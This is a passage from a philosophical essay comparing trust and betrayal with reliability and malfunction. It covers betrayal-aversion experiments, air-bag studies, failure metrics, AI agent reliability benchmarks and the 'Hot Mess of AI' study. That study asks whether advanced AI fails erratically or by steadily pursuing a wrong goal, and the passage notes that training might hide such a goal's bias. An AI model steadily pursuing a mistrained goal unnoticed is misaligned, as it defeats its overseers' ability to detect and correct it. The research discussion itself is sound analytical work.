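U(10) = p × U(15) + (1 − p) × U(8), so p = [U(10) − U(8)] / [U(15) − U(8)].

If every dollar matters equally to her, p is 2/7, or about 0.29. If losing money through a stranger's choice also feels worse than losing it in a lottery, by an amount worth b dollars, the bad outcome is worth 8 − b and p becomes (2 + b)/(7 + b). For p to reach 0.54, b must be about 3.9. On these assumptions, someone who demands a 54% chance acts as if the stranger's choice hurt her by nearly $4 on top of the $2 she loses. The same calculation for the Risky Dictator game gives about 35 cents.

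Bohnet and Zeckhauser call this extra loss a betrayal cost. In Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal*, Bohnet concludes that trust is partly about "the willingness to be betrayed". That is close to the possibility reading, but the experiment gives it less support than she suggests. The instructions used neutral terms such as "Person Y chooses 2", and nobody asked the participants whether they would feel betrayed, so "betrayal" is the experimenters' explanation of the gap between 0.54 and 0.32. The strangers had promised nothing and would remain anonymous. A stranger who took the $22 could not have betrayed anyone on Margalit's account or on Stout's, and it is hard to see what commitment she would have broken on Hawley's.

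Bohnet and Zeckhauser discuss several explanations other than betrayal. People may dislike giving up control or having to judge a stranger's character. They may not want to put someone in an awkward position, or to owe their winnings to another person's kindness. Bohnet and Zeckhauser favor betrayal as the explanation because, in other experiments, employers who have offered high wages will pay to punish workers who then shirk. Someone who merely disliked losing control would have no reason to do that. But people punish unfairness even when they have not trusted anyone. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) describes the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other can accept the division or destroy the whole sum. People often destroy it when the offer is small.

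Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi also question whether such games measure trust. In the most common version, the first player sends some money to the second, the experimenter triples it, and the second player may return a share. In an experiment by Cox, first players sent $5.97 on average, and $3.63 when the second player could not return anything. So some of what looks like trust in these games is probably generosity.

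### Replications and criticisms

In *Betrayal Aversion*, Bohnet, Greig and colleagues ran a similar comparison in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States. They found that people were generally less willing to take a risk on a person than on chance. Harvard Magazine puts the gap at 10 to 20 percent in the United States, Switzerland and Brazil.

Later researchers doubted that betrayal explained all of this. *What you don't know won't hurt you*, a laboratory study, points to loss aversion, the tendency to mind a loss more than one enjoys an equal gain. Participants may have expected different odds from strangers than from lotteries, and so counted different outcomes as losses.

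Aimone, Ball and King-Casas (2015), in *The Betrayal Aversion Elicitation Task*, dealt with this by having each of 56 students in Virginia answer both questions. The students knew that the odds in both games came from the choices of the same group of people. On average they demanded odds of 53.5% from a person and 49.4% from chance, a gap of about 4 percentage points, compared with the 22 that Bohnet and Zeckhauser found. Twenty-five students demanded better odds from a person, 18 demanded better odds from chance, and 13 treated the two alike. If 43 people tossed coins, they would often split at least this unevenly. Aimone and colleagues loosely call the 18 "betrayal seekers", but a student who answered two unfamiliar questions a little carelessly could easily have ended up in either group.

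Stronger evidence comes from an earlier experiment they review, in which investors could avoid finding out whether a particular person had betrayed them, and 46.2% did so. A dislike of bad odds does not easily explain this preference for not knowing. In another experiment that spared investors the hurt of betrayal in a similar way, the people they trusted cheated more often. The experimenters suggest that these people felt freer to cheat because it would no longer hurt anyone's feelings. If so, the cheaters were treating the hurt as the main thing wrong with betrayal. That is a mistake if Joanne wrongs Sally by passing on her secret even when Sally never hears of it.

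Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that the original method does not separate a dislike of betrayal from a dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion. Bohnet and her colleagues had thought that unknown odds could make no difference, because participants only named a cut-off, and their guesses about the true probability should not affect it. Li and colleagues reply that this holds only for people who consider each possible probability separately, and that many people don't.

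Their own method measures the attitude to unknown odds directly. They find the lottery with known odds that a participant values as much as a bet on an uncertain event. Suppose a woman values a bet that a stranger will be honest as much as a 40% chance of the same prize, and values a bet that he will be dishonest equally. One of the two bets must win, so her figures should add up to 100%. They add up to only 80% because she dislikes not knowing the odds, whatever she thinks of the stranger. Using this method, Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion. People did treat uncertainty about human choices differently from uncertainty about nature, but they did so even when nobody could betray them.

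Fetchenhauer, Lang and colleagues (2020), in *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?*, found the opposite of the original effect. In two studies with 841 participants, people were more willing to risk money on a person than on a lottery when they thought their chances of winning were equal. The researchers think people feel uneasy about showing distrust. Dunning, Schlösser and Fetchenhauer, in *Trust versus Rationality*, argue more generally that trust does not come only from rational self-interest. The finding fits O'Neil's idea that trusting someone honours him, which implies that withholding trust can insult him, even if he is a stranger.

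The disagreement continues. In *Rage Against the Machine or Humans?*, Delle Foglie, Papa and Spagnolo found that people trusted a human less than a machine that copied human choices, even after accounting for people's attitudes to unknown odds. Together, the studies suggest that some people dread betrayal by strangers, but that the average effect is probably much smaller than the first experiment suggested and may depend on how the experiment is designed.

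Even a large and stable effect would bear mainly on the readiness reading. It would show that people expect to feel something worse than disappointment when a person fails them, which would count against the critics who think betrayal adds nothing to the risk. It would not show that trust requires this feeling. The participants who demanded the best odds were the least willing to trust, so their dread kept them from trusting and can hardly have been part of their trust. A null result would not damage the possibility reading, because people can be open to a wrong without worrying about it.

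### Air bags that kill

Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff (2003) studied betrayal by things. As Aimone and colleagues describe it, participants chose between two cars that differed only in their air bags. With the first air bag, a driver in a serious accident had a 2% risk of dying. With the second, the risk was 1%, plus a 0.01% chance that the air bag itself would deploy with enough force to kill someone who would otherwise have survived. In 10,000 serious accidents, 200 people would die with the first air bag and 101 with the second, including one killed by the air bag itself.

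A person who cared only about survival would choose the second car. Yet *Safety First?* (Koehler and Gershoff, 2011) reports that people tend to accept less protection overall to rule out a tiny chance that the thing protecting them will harm them. Vaccines that occasionally cause disease raise the same problem. Koehler and Gershoff's explanation is that people trust safety products, even though products cannot make promises, and feel betrayed when these products cause the harm they were meant to prevent. The 2003 study also found that people see more betrayal when the offender had a duty to protect. Participants rated treason by a military officer as a greater betrayal than treason by an orchestra conductor.

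If Koehler and Gershoff are right, the study raises a problem for Holton's view, because people seem ready to feel betrayed even by an air bag. Holton could reply that these people take the participant stance towards the air bag, but that is hard to believe of someone comparing two cars in a questionnaire. He could more plausibly reply that their feeling is misplaced, but he would then be giving up the readiness reading for the fittingness reading.

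However, a choice between cars is only indirect evidence of a feeling. People may be picturing the manufacturer, who can betray them, or the irony of paying for the device that kills them. They may also judge harm that a product causes more harshly than harm it fails to prevent. One of the five studies in *Safety First?* supports this last explanation, since people avoided the safer product less when Koehler and Gershoff presented the betrayal as an omission instead of an action. People also chose more safely after seeing positive images or a picture of the risks, and when choosing for someone else.

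The feeling may be real but misplaced. In *Betrayal aversion is reasonable*, Koehler and Gershoff (2005) reply to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had treated such choices as a misapplied moral rule of thumb. They suggest that it may be reasonable to avoid the possibility of betrayal by a safety product. But a choice can be reasonable even when the feeling behind it is misplaced. A man may sensibly stay out of the cellar to avoid being terrified by spiders, even if the spiders are harmless. Similarly, someone might sensibly avoid a product that would leave her feeling betrayed, although the product cannot betray her. Even this defence looks weak for the air bags, where avoiding the feeling almost doubles the risk of death.

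Koehler and Gershoff's results therefore provide little evidence about the fittingness reading. Whether an air bag can betray its owner depends on whether it owed her anything, and counting people's choices cannot show that.

### What betrayers remember doing

Laboratory games involve strangers and small sums, but most betrayals people remember involve neither. In *The Things We Do to Each Other*, Lalot, Bertram and colleagues (2026) asked people to describe a time they had betrayed someone. They analysed answers in English, French and German from 1,131 people, most of them from Britain, the United States, Switzerland, France and Germany.

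Disloyalty and unfaithfulness, usually towards a romantic partner, accounted for 32% of the cases, disappointing someone's hopes or expectations for 23%, revealing secrets for 15% and lying for 13%. Some of the stories are very mild. A man had offered to help a friend move house and backed out as the day approached. A woman had only arranged a nice dinner for her partner's major birthday. Another man had secretly eaten sweets during a month when he and his partner had promised to give them up.

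These stories are weak evidence against Stout, who would say that such people had merely let someone down, and against Baier's distinction between betrayal and disappointment. Before asking for a story, Lalot and colleagues told participants that they would use "betrayal" for a range of situations, including "to disappoint the hopes or expectations of another". The man who backed out of the house move was answering with that definition in front of him, so his answer shows that he felt bad about it, but not that he would have called it a betrayal without prompting.

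The same caution applies to the comparison between countries. Lalot and colleagues found almost no differences in the kinds of betrayal people reported, except that disappointed expectations were somewhat more common in the United States than in France. They infer that people in these countries understand betrayal in much the same way. This supports the translation test, but participants in every country had read the same broad definition. Even with that definition, when participants and researchers classified the same stories, they agreed in only 59% of cases, partly because some participants classified infidelities as lying.

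Margalit claims that betrayal requires a thick relationship. The stories mostly involve partners, friends and family, but 106 cases come from the workplace and 64 involve mere acquaintances. The instructions again prompted participants, this time by mentioning partners, friends, family and colleagues. Lalot and colleagues acknowledge that this may have steered people away from strangers, so we can't use the study to estimate how often strangers betray one another.

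One finding that depends less on the wording is that betrayers said the victim had never found out in 23% of cases, and weren't sure in another 12%. One man recalled seeing other people at the start of a relationship, while he was still making up his mind about it, and his partner never found out. The partner had no feeling of betrayal to measure, but the man still gave this as an occasion when he had betrayed someone. Lalot and colleagues define betrayal as someone's perception of a violation, which can be the betrayer's own. But the man evidently meant that he should have told his partner, not just that he perceived a violation.

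## Unreliability and unpredictability

Unreliability and unpredictability are different, because a thing can become less reliable and more predictable at the same time, as an ordinary pump does if it runs for long enough. But people often use "unreliable" and "unpredictable" for the same fault, which is partly why unpredictability is an obvious candidate for the opposite of reliability, as betrayal is of trust.

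Engineers write R(t) for the probability that a device runs until time t without failing. Its unreliability over the same period is F(t) = 1 − R(t), the probability that it fails before then. Suppose a pump has a constant failure rate of 0.001 an hour. In any given hour, a pump that is still working has about one chance in a thousand of failing. To last 100 hours it must survive every one of them, and 0.999 multiplied by itself 100 times is about 0.905. For a constant failure rate λ, the exact formula is

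R(t) = e^(−λt), so R(100) = e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.905.

The pump therefore has a 90.5% chance of lasting 100 hours and a 9.5% chance of failing first.

F(t) keeps rising with t, but uncertainty about whether the pump will last that long first rises and then falls. The pump will almost certainly last ten hours and almost certainly need a repair within six months. Uncertainty peaks at about four weeks, when the pump is as likely to have failed as not.

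### Measuring uncertainty

The usual measure of this uncertainty is entropy, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. If a device fails with probability p, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

One bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss, and zero means the observer knows what will happen. The table gives the figures for the pump.

| Running time | Reliability R | Unreliability F | Entropy in bits |
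|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| 100 hours | 0.905 | 0.095 | 0.45 |
| 693 hours | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 4,605 hours | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Failure probabilities of 1% and 99% give the same entropy, so a device that nearly always fails is as predictable as one that nearly always works. Reducing a device's failure rate from 99% to 50% would make it far more reliable but much less predictable.

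Entropy is average surprise, so it can hide how surprising a single failure is. The surprise of an event with probability p is −log₂ p, so the less often a device fails, the more surprising each failure is. A failure carries about 6.6 bits of surprise if the device fails 1% of the time, compared with 1 bit if it fails half the time.

Predicting whether a device will fail is also different from predicting when. If a lamp always burns out after exactly 1,000 hours, its owner can predict when it will fail. Pumps with a constant failure rate may have the same average life, but only 37% of them last 1,000 hours, and nobody can say which. A pump's age doesn't help predict how long it has left, so one that has already run for 900 hours has the same 82% chance of lasting another 200 as a new one.

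### The van and the thermometer

These figures assume an observer who knows only the failure rate. Suppose an old van fails to start on 10% of days, which are exactly the days with frost. Without any information about the weather, its owner faces an uncertainty of about 0.47 bits each morning. If she buys a thermometer, this falls to zero, because she can tell before turning the key whether the van will start. If she relies instead on a forecast that predicts frost on 10% of days, and about 80% of those predictions are correct, her average uncertainty is about 0.21 bits.

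The van still fails on one day in ten. The thermometer may allow its owner to take the bus on frosty mornings, so that the van never lets her down, but only because she no longer drives it in frost. Reliability always depends on the stated conditions, so she has learned which conditions matter rather than how reliable the van really is. It was already perfectly reliable above freezing before she bought the thermometer.

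A system can also surprise people while working correctly. Andras, Esterle and colleagues, in *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, give the example of a satellite navigation system that sends a driver along an unfamiliar route. They think a few surprises like this can outweigh a long record of expected behaviour in the driver's mind, unless she learns that an accident has blocked the usual road. The explanation makes the detour predictable in hindsight, but it doesn't make the system any better at finding routes, which it already did well.

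Another example is AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays the board game Go. Some of its moves were effective even though human experts could not explain them. A spectator might be almost certain that it would win but have no idea where it would play next. So it makes little sense to call something unpredictable without saying which aspect of its behaviour is hard to predict.

### How a system fails

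*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines reliability as "continuity of correct service" and treats it as one part of dependability, along with availability, safety, integrity and maintainability. (It defines trust as accepted dependence, even if the acceptance is unwilling, which most philosophers would call reliance.) The paper does not list predictability as a part of dependability, but its classification of failures covers much of what people mean by the word.

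| Aspect of the failure | Main distinctions | A faulty signal |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | wrong content, wrong timing, halting, erratic output | shows green instead of red, turns red too late, goes dark, flickers between colours |
| Detectability | signalled or unsignalled | an alarm sounds in the control room, or nobody there knows |
| Consistency | the same or different for different users | every driver sees green, or one sees green and another sees red |
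| Consequences | from minor to catastrophic | a train waits for no reason, or two trains collide |

"Consistent" here means that all users perceive the same failure, not that the system fails in the same way every day.

Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-controlled if it fails only in the ways its specification allows, and only to an acceptable extent. An example is a signal that turns red whenever its circuit breaks. Every driver knows what the signal will do when the circuit breaks, even if nobody can predict when that will happen. A railway might sensibly prefer this signal to one that broke half as often but could then show any colour.

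They also distinguish solid faults, which engineers can trigger again at will, from elusive ones, which they can't. Most faults that remain in large, complex software are elusive, because they depend on rare combinations of the system's internal state and the requests it receives. An elusive fault need not be random. The van's trouble would be elusive for a mechanic who only saw the van in a heated garage, and solid once someone told him about the frost.

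### Measuring AI agents

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, examine these ideas for AI agents, which are programs that use language models to carry out tasks such as searching the web or changing an airline booking. In their view, the classical definition of reliability as the probability of running without failure doesn't yet transfer to agents, because nobody has settled what counts as a failure for an agent or what demands and conditions it will meet.

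They therefore measure four aspects of an agent's behaviour with twelve metrics. Consistency is whether repeated attempts at a task turn out the same way, and robustness is how well the agent copes with reworded instructions and faulty tools. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success. Safety, in their narrow sense, is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

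Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents attempted each of 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 customer-service tasks five times. Where possible, the researchers turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' choice of words. Results still varied between attempts, for reasons such as arithmetic rounding and server load. A customer can't predict this variation, though an engineer who knew everything about the system might be able to.

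Their measure of outcome consistency is the average of (2p − 1)² across tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on each task. An agent that succeeds on half its attempts at every task scores 0. Agents that always succeed and agents that always fail both score 1, just as failure rates of 1% and 99% have the same entropy.

Two agents each succeed on 60% of their attempts. One always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, so it scores 1. The other has a 60% chance of success on every task, so it scores (0.2)², or 0.04. Both have the same chance of completing a randomly chosen task, but the first agent's owner can find out which tasks it fails and do those herself.

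(Real scores in this test would be somewhat flattering. Five attempts can't split evenly between success and failure, so an agent whose results were pure coin tosses would score 0.2 on average instead of 0.)

Outcome consistency was low for all the models. An overall score combining consistency, robustness and predictability improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. The improvement was moderate on the customer-service tasks and barely visible on the general ones. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task. Rabanser and colleagues show most of these results in charts. *New Paper*, a post by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan about an earlier draft, gave outcome-consistency scores of 30% to 75%, but readers then found a mistake in the draft's calculation of that measure, so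 those figures may be wrong.

The findings on predictability cover both calibration and discrimination. After each task, the researchers asked the agent how confident it was that it had succeeded. An agent is well calibrated if it succeeds on about 80% of the tasks where it reports 80% confidence. It discriminates well if it reports more confidence on the tasks it gets right than on those it gets wrong.

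Good calibration does not guarantee good discrimination. If the van's owner has no thermometer and says every morning that there is a 10% chance the van won't start, she is perfectly calibrated, but she can't tell a bad morning from a good one. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models were noticeably better calibrated than older ones. On the general tasks, however, the models' discrimination, meaning their ability to predict which attempts would fail, had not improved much, and some of the newest models were worse.

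Rabanser and colleagues make unpredictability a part of unreliability by including predictability in their overall score. This differs mostly in vocabulary from the view that the two are different quantities. They report accuracy separately, and *New Paper* says that accuracy is about the rate of failures and reliability about their nature. When engineers talk about the reliability of a pump, they mean something closer to accuracy in this sense. An agent that failed every task and always reported zero confidence would have perfect scores for outcome consistency and calibration, though nobody would call it a reliable assistant.

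They also claim that predictable failures are better than rarer unpredictable ones. That depends on whether the user can act on the prediction. A man who drives to the shops once a week might well choose a van that fails only in frost over one that fails on 1% of days at random, since he can wait for a day without frost. A midwife should choose the van that fails at random, because she can't postpone a birth until the frost clears.

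### Two wrong clocks

A count of failures doesn't measure their size or direction. For example, one clock might always be five minutes slow, while another is five minutes fast or five minutes slow at random each time someone looks at it. If a passenger needs the time to the nearest minute, both clocks have a failure rate of 100%, so both are certain to fail him, but he can predict the reading of only the first.

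Statisticians separate the two faults by splitting the average squared error:

average squared error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the average error, counting slow as negative and fast as positive. Variance is the average squared distance of the errors from that average. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. The slow clock has a bias of −5 and no variance. The random clock has no bias, because its errors cancel out on average, and a variance of 25. Both clocks therefore have an average squared error of 25, which is entirely systematic for the slow clock and entirely erratic for the random one.

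Anyone who knows that the slow clock is five minutes behind can add five minutes and get the exact time. Kant's neighbours could likewise have set their clocks just as well by him if he had always gone out five minutes late. The random clock can't be corrected this way, but averaging several independent random clocks reduces the error. The average of four has a variance of 25/4, or 6.25, so the typical error falls from five minutes to two and a half. Averaging doesn't correct slow clocks, because the average of four is still five minutes slow.

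Most real clocks have some of both faults. A clock that is seven minutes slow half the time and one minute fast the other half is three minutes slow on average. Its mean squared error is again 25, of which 9 is bias and 16, or 64%, is variance.

### Systematic and incoherent errors in AI

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) calculate this percentage for language models and call it error-incoherence. They wanted to know whether advanced AI systems will fail by steadily pursuing the wrong goal or by behaving erratically, the "hot mess" of the title. Error-incoherence would be 0% for the slow clock and 100% for the random one.

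The researchers asked models each question at least 30 times and compared the answers with the correct one. For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities instead of minutes. The questions covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Newer models have since overtaken all of them.

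The longer the models reasoned, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* argues that such experiments don't settle the paper's conclusion. One problem is that models reason for longer about harder questions, so the erratic answers might be due to the questions' difficulty. Hägele and colleagues partly address this by comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question. Variance made up a clearly larger share of the error in the longer attempts, though they were about as accurate.

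This comparison is much better, but it still doesn't show that long reasoning causes erratic errors. A model may reason for longer because it has already gone wrong, just as people take longer to get home because they got lost.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Among the Qwen3 models, variance made up a smaller share of the larger models' error on easy questions. On the hardest questions, that share stayed the same or rose with size, though Hägele and colleagues describe the trend as noisy. The larger models were more accurate at every difficulty level.

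A model can become more predictable even as variance makes up a larger share of its error. Suppose a clockmaker repairs a clock, and its squared error falls from 25 to 5. Bias contributed 16 and variance 9 before the repair, and they contribute 1 and 4 afterwards. The clock's readings are easier to predict because variance has fallen by more than half, although its error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, has risen from 36% to 80%.

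*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical blog post, similarly points out that a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent, while a broken model that always gave the same answer would count as extremely coherent. Sohl-Dickstein, an author of the "Hot Mess" paper, agreed about the broken model in his reply. As with the slow clock, a measure of how errors vary should give this result, but it makes "coherent" a misleading word, since the word suggests a mind with a plan. In the same discussion, another author conceded that the term had caused confusion and preferred "cross-sample error-consistency".

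When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, but the bias stayed the same. They point out that averaging is often impossible for a system acting in the world, where an action such as deleting a customer's files may be impossible to undo and repeat.

What counts as variance also depends on what the experimenter holds fixed. The van's failures look random if nobody records the temperature, but they are completely systematic if only frosty days are counted. Hägele and colleagues varied the worked examples that came before each science or general-knowledge question, so some of the variance they measured may be a regular response to particular examples. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that their measure combines at least three kinds of failure with different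 causes and remedies. If so, a better diagnosis might make some of the apparent incoherence predictable without preventing any errors.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. Their results give this some support for tasks like those they tested, where they believe the models had been trained towards the right goal. They accept that bias could dominate where the training goal is wrong. In that case, training could remove the variance long before anyone notices the bias.

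### "You never know"

Someone might reply that in ordinary English, "unreliable" often just means "unpredictable". If a colleague is always twenty minutes late, the others can start the meeting at twenty past. The colleague they will call unreliable is the one who is sometimes early and sometimes an hour late, because they can't plan around him. Similarly, nobody calls a bus unreliable after the company has closed the route, because everyone knows it won't come. *New Paper*, by Rabanser and colleagues, relies on this usage when it says that reliable coworkers are "not right today and wrong tomorrow".

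This is a fair description of what people often want to complain about, but it doesn't show that the two words mean the same thing. "The lift is unreliable" suggests the lift sometimes works, because a speaker who knew it never did would normally say it was broken. Similarly, "some of the guests have left" suggests others are still there. A speaker can withdraw a suggestion of this kind without contradicting herself. "The lift is unreliable. In fact, it hasn't worked once since March" is a little sarcastic but makes sense, whereas "You never know with that lift. In fact, it hasn't worked once since March" sounds like a change of mind.

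There is also a mathematical reason why people seldom need to distinguish unreliability from unpredictability. As long as a thing fails less than half the time, a higher failure rate brings more uncertainty. For example, a rise from 1% to 10% increases the entropy from 0.08 to 0.47 bits. A higher failure rate reduces uncertainty only when a thing fails more often than it works, and most owners have discarded it by then.

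The adverb "reliably" is closer in meaning to "predictably" than "reliable" is to "predictable". An office worker may say that the printer reliably jams on the last page, but she wouldn't call the printer reliable. Similarly, someone who says "Trust Tom to forget the keys" isn't praising Tom. People who use "unreliable" to mean "unpredictable" aren't making a mistake, but they need another word for a smoke alarm that never goes off in a fire, because its failure is predictable.

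## Whether reliability has a counterpart to betrayal

A smoke alarm that never goes off is unreliable but perfectly predictable, so unpredictability can't simply be the opposite of reliability. Unpredictability might still be to reliability what betrayal is to trust. The table compares reliability with trust, using a smoke alarm and a friend who knows a secret as examples.

| | Trusting a friend with a secret | Relying on a smoke alarm |
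|---|---|---|
| Property | trustworthiness: he keeps secrets | reliability: it nearly always sounds in a fire |
| Lack of the property | untrustworthiness: he is a gossip | unreliability: it often stays silent |
| Event of failure | breach of trust, perhaps a betrayal: he tells someone | failure, perhaps a malfunction: there is a fire and it stays silent |
| Response | resentment, feeling betrayed | disappointment, annoyance |

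Betrayal belongs in the third row. Unpredictability fits best in the second, though not very well, because it depends on what an observer knows. The proposed pair therefore compares an event, betrayal, with a property, unpredictability, which an alarm can have for years without anything going wrong.

Betrayal doesn't require surprise, so pairing it with an unpredicted failure is an imperfect way to repair the comparison. The pairing is appealing because both are events and betrayals often come as a surprise.

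### Predictable traitors and erratic friends

A betrayal can be predictable. Suppose a civil servant sells secret papers to a foreign embassy on the first Monday of every month, and the security service has known about it for a year. The sales no longer surprise the officers who follow him, but each one still betrays his country, just as Judas betrayed Jesus despite being expected to. He may be unpredictable to his colleagues, who don't know about the sales, but his next sale would still be a betrayal if the officers told the whole department the day before.

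The opposite case is a friend who is unpredictable about almost everything except her loyalty. Rosa arrives two hours late or a day early, so nobody would rely on her to bring the cake. But in twenty years she has never repeated a secret or sided against a friend.

That exception suggests a better version of the proposal, in which betrayal corresponds to unpredictability about loyalty in particular, but a person's loyalty can be unpredictable without any betrayal. Suppose you tell a secret to a new friend and have no idea whether he will keep it. If he keeps it all his life, he has never betrayed you, even if you were never sure he would.

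### Where the norm in a malfunction comes from

"Failure" is in the right row of the table, but it covers too much. Franssen's *The normativity of artefacts* gives the example of someone who uses a cardboard box as a chair and has only himself to blame if it collapses. The box failed to hold him, though it wasn't made to hold people. "Disappointment" names a response, and it can occur on both sides of the table, since a forgetful friend disappoints people too.

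Malfunction is a stronger candidate because it involves a norm. Franssen points out that if we hammer in a pin with a stone and the stone cracks, we don't readily say that our hammer is broken. We would say so if the handle of a real hammer snapped, because the hammer would have fallen short of a standard that never applied to the stone.

Ruth Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) explains this standard through a thing's history. Roughly, a thing has a proper function if it is a copy of earlier things that did something useful, and it exists partly because they did it. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. A diseased heart that can't pump still has pumping as its function, which is why we can call it defective. A new invention has no ancestors, so it gets its function from whatever produced it, such as the inventor's intention to make something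 that opens cans. It can be a can opener even if it has never opened a can.

Something can have a proper function even if it usually fails to perform it. Millikan points out that mating displays are for attracting mates, even though most displays may fail to attract one. A display that fails nine times out of ten may therefore have nothing wrong with it.

Something can also be unreliable without malfunctioning. Millikan imagines that a random collision of molecules produces an exact double of you. On her account, the double's heart has no proper function, because it has the wrong history, so it can't be defective. Similarly, if lightning struck a scrapyard and fused the metal into an exact copy of a factory-made pump, the copy would be as reliable as the original. But it wouldn't malfunction when it stopped, because it was never supposed to pump. Many people will find this hard to accept,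 as Millikan expects. She compares such cases to fool's gold, which can deceive people who know what the word "gold" means.

If she is right, malfunction resembles betrayal in that both depend on the past in a way that reliability doesn't. Whether a stopped pump has malfunctioned depends on where it came from, and whether a disclosure is a betrayal depends on what happened earlier between the people involved. For example, two people may be equally likely to repeat what they hear, but only one may have promised not to.

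Philosophers disagree about whether one theory of function can cover both organs, such as hearts, and artefacts, such as pumps. *Biological and cultural proper functions in comparative perspective* argues that biological ideas such as fitness have no simple equivalent for artefacts. Lynne Rudder Baker (2009) relies on intentions instead. In *The Metaphysics of Malfunction*, she says an artefact malfunctions when it fails to do what its makers intended, even though a competent person is trying to use it in the conditions it was designed for. The task must also be physically possible, so a perpetual motion machine's failure doesn't count as a malfunction.

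The word "malfunction" can name either a condition or an event. In *Malfunctioning Artifacts*, Toyoshima and Jansen use Jansen's earlier distinction between having a malfunction and malfunctioning. A car with a fuel-soaked ignition plug has a malfunction while it sits in the garage, because it wouldn't start if someone tried to start it. It is malfunctioning only when someone turns the key and it doesn't start. Having a malfunction therefore belongs in the second row of the table, with untrustworthiness, and only malfunctioning belongs beside betrayal.

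### What a malfunction lacks

A malfunction can occur without a victim. If a lamp on a timer fails to come on in an empty house, it has malfunctioned, even if the owners never find out and lose nothing by it. A betrayal can also go unnoticed and do no practical harm, as Joanne's indiscretion did, but it always wrongs somebody.

Franssen's analysis helps to explain the difference. He thinks that to call a drill malfunctioning is to say that its features give people a reason not to drill with it. The reason need not be decisive. A robber whose gun has jammed may still find it useful to wave around. But the reason not to use a malfunctioning drill applies to the user, not to the drill. When we say that a friend shouldn't have sold your letters, we mean that he had a reason not to sell them and ignored it.

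Norms can apply to artefacts without giving them obligations. De Ridder (2006), in *The (Alleged) Inherent Normativity of Technological Explanations*, mentions the idea that an artefact with a proper function ought to behave in specific ways, and people do say that a kettle ought to switch itself off. "Ought" can express only a standard in such cases, as it does when we say that a healthy adult's heart ought to beat between about 60 and 100 times a minute at rest. The heart has no duty to beat at that rate.

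Baker's definition includes something like an excuse. A car with an empty tank is not malfunctioning, and neither is a computer that won't work for a two-year-old. But in these cases nothing has gone wrong with the machine. They resemble Ben's failure to harvest Albert's crops, which on Hinchman's view broke no promise. Ben also failed to harvest Andrew's crops, and though he had a good excuse, he still owed an apology. Malfunctions have no equivalent of this second failure. If an engineer finds that frost cracked the pump, the frost explains the malfunction but doesn't excuse it, because a malfunction is not a wrong that needs excusing.

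D'Cruz's *Trust and Distrust* reports Hawley's point that if I discover I have wrongly distrusted you, I may owe you an apology. I normally owe you nothing for misjudging how reliable you are. If you are always sociable at parties and I have failed to notice, I haven't insulted you. Similarly, a householder who blames the boiler for a leak that came from the roof owes no one an apology, though he would owe the plumber one if he had blamed him too.

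Sometimes a malfunction does involve someone who has been wronged and is owed an apology. Franssen thinks that when makers hand over a product, their predictions about how it will behave have "the force of a promise" for the buyer. If a manufacturer sells a heater knowing that it overheats, its customers have a serious complaint. But the complaint is against the manufacturer, and it would be just as strong if their own heater had never overheated.

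Malfunction is therefore a poor counterpart to betrayal but a good one to a breach of trust, since in both a malfunction and a breach, someone or something fails to do what they were supposed to do.

### Incompetence and bad will

Suppose two couriers each fail to deliver two parcels in every hundred. One accidentally leaves them on buses, and the other steals them, choosing at random so that nobody will notice a pattern. A company that counts only how many parcels arrive will correctly rate both couriers as 98% reliable, although only the thief has betrayed it.

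In a conference abstract, Goldberg (2026) says he thinks trustworthiness requires both competence and the right motivation. He says people respond much more strongly to a lack of the right motivation than to incompetence, and that they speak of resentment and betrayal when the motivation is missing. Their response may also depend on whether the person showed ill will or merely too little care. He cites no measurements, but the claim is plausible. D'Cruz describes a similar pattern in distrust, where suspicion of ill will brings resentment and doubts about someone's competence bring wariness or irritation.

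A breach through incompetence can be very like a malfunction. If a surgeon's hand slips because of an undiagnosed tremor, a fault in her hand has harmed her patient much as a fault in her instruments might have. But if she had known about the tremor and operated anyway to protect her career, the patient could reasonably feel betrayed by her decision to operate, even if the slip were exactly the same.

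This makes it hard to separate incompetence sharply from bad will. D'Cruz imagines that your nephew, who has just qualified as a lawyer, urges you to let him represent you in a difficult case. You don't doubt his commitment, but you think he is too inexperienced. D'Cruz thinks distrust would be appropriate if the nephew is ignoring a professional duty to know his own limits. Hawley likewise holds that trustworthy people try to avoid commitments they aren't competent to meet. A ladder that is too weak for a heavy man has no such duty, and any warning has to come from a label that someone puts on it.

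"Bad will" must also have a broad meaning here. The thief may have nothing against the company and simply want the money. He still shows bad will because he knowingly took parcels that weren't his, whereas the clumsy courier was trying to deliver every one.

### Distrust and unreliability

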